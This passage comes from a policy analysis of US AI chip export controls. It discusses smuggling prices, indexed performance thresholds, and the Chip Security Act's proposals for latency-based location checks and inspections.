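The figures for smuggled chips come from reports of about $1 billion of sales in mid-2025, which Epoch AI equates to about 24,000 chips with the combined speed of 44,000 H100s. For the same speed, a buyer willing to break American law paid less than a third as much as one who followed it. Smugglers charge more than the ordinary price, often 1.5 to 2 times as much, but the newest chips are so much faster that they are still good value. Black-market prices have since risen, at least for some buyers. In November 2026,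 Downing reported a price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s.

Lind and Mastanduno quote an expert who thought a Chinese company might need 3,000 H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s, which would also triple the cost. That estimate is probably too high. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so the estimate would hold only if the H800's slower links wasted two-thirds of its computing power, and DeepSeek's engineers reportedly avoided most of that loss.

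The January 2026 rule reduced the extra cost for approved buyers. If Nvidia added the whole 25 percent government fee to the price of an H200, a Chinese company would pay 25 percent more than an American one for the same chip, which is within the range Livermore gave for clusters.

### Scheduled updates and indexed limits

The simplest remedy for a limit that falls behind is to review it regularly. Aarne and Petrie want governments to monitor thresholds continuously, tightening them if smaller clusters prove dangerous and loosening them if oversight works well. Ansari describes a similar problem outside export controls, in the European Union's AI Act, which puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Officials can change that threshold, but the act has no formula for doing so, even though the computing power used for the leading models has doubled about every six months.

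The government began regular reviews of the computer limits in 1999. It then revised the limits much more often, but the evidence did not improve, because officials still relied on manufacturers' forecasts. A review schedule for AI chip rules would solve only the problem of late revisions. Chinese buyers who expected a tighter limit would also know when to stock up.

An indexed limit would rise automatically with the best American chip, so officials wouldn't need forecasts or frequent reviews. The limit of 21,000 is 37.5 percent of the B300's TPP. If the government fixed the limit at that share and chips improved by 62 percent a year, the limit would rise to about 34,000 in one year and 55,000 in two.

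This has some of the advantages that Sandia's index of sales would have had in 2000. An index also suits the present aim better than the old one, because it is designed to keep a lead constant. But designers can find ways around the test, as critics of benchmarks have long objected. The B300 owes its high TPP to its speed with 4-bit numbers. If officials used its 8-bit speed instead, the same share would give a limit of 13,500, which would exclude the H200. A manufacturer could therefore loosen the limit for every chip by adding one very fast mode to its best product. Officials could reduce this problem by measuring at a fixed bit length, as Del Sozzo and colleagues did. They would still have to decide how large the lead should be, and nobody has produced the assessment of military risk that GAO asked for in 1998 to support that kind of decision.

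### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The remedy closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025. Within a year of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to do this: data center inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip itself.

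The last of these relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in four milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 800 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 400 kilometers. A reply from a chip in Guangzhou, more than 2,500 kilometers away, would take at least about 25 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away.

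The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him the company could meet them. Foster has an interest in saying so, and the representatives put nothing in writing. But Burga also thinks advanced chips already have the functions a location check needs.

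The objections to monitoring devices that GAO heard in 2000 apply here too, though Burga has a good answer to the one about tampering. An owner can easily disconnect a chip, but a chip that stops replying attracts attention. To forge replies, a smuggler would probably have to extract a secret key from each chip and imitate the right delay thousands of times. Burga accepts that a hostile government might manage this, so the proposal would not make exports to China safe. Inspectors would also have to deal with chips that stop replying because they are broken or a legitimate customer keeps them offline.

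The privacy objection is weaker than in 2000 because the check gives only a rough location and customers have few other places to buy comparable chips. But no one has answered the complaint that a monitoring device cannot show how the owner is using a machine. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Johor, a location check will show only that the chip is in Johor. Location checks could expose smuggling but would do nothing about renting, which accounts for more computing power, according to ChinaTalk. Devices that measure what a chip is doing might help, but Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get them into wide use.

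Burga would use location checks to loosen controls for some buyers. Burga proposed cutting the Diffusion Rule's license-free allowance from 1,700 H100s a year to 200 in countries where diversion was likely, such as Malaysia, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. The government has since repealed that rule, but it could apply the same idea to licenses for the countries on its new list. This would give manufacturers a reason to build better location checks, whereas the MTOPS limits only gave them a reason to ask for higher limits.

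The bill would also let the Commerce Department choose inspections instead of signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), an analysis by a blogger with no legal training, notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced. The criticism is sound, because American inspectors in China had to ask permission in 1998, and smugglers now prepare for announced visits. Allen cites an investigation that found smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attaching the copies to other machines before inspectors arrived.

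As of early December 2026, supporters were trying to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defense authorization act. Congress used the same kind of law in 1997 to impose the notices and visits for tier 3. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The 1997 provisions named a unit of performance that officials stopped using nine years later and required visits that they could not keep up with. The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of technique to the Commerce Department, so officials could replace a method that fails without waiting for Congress.
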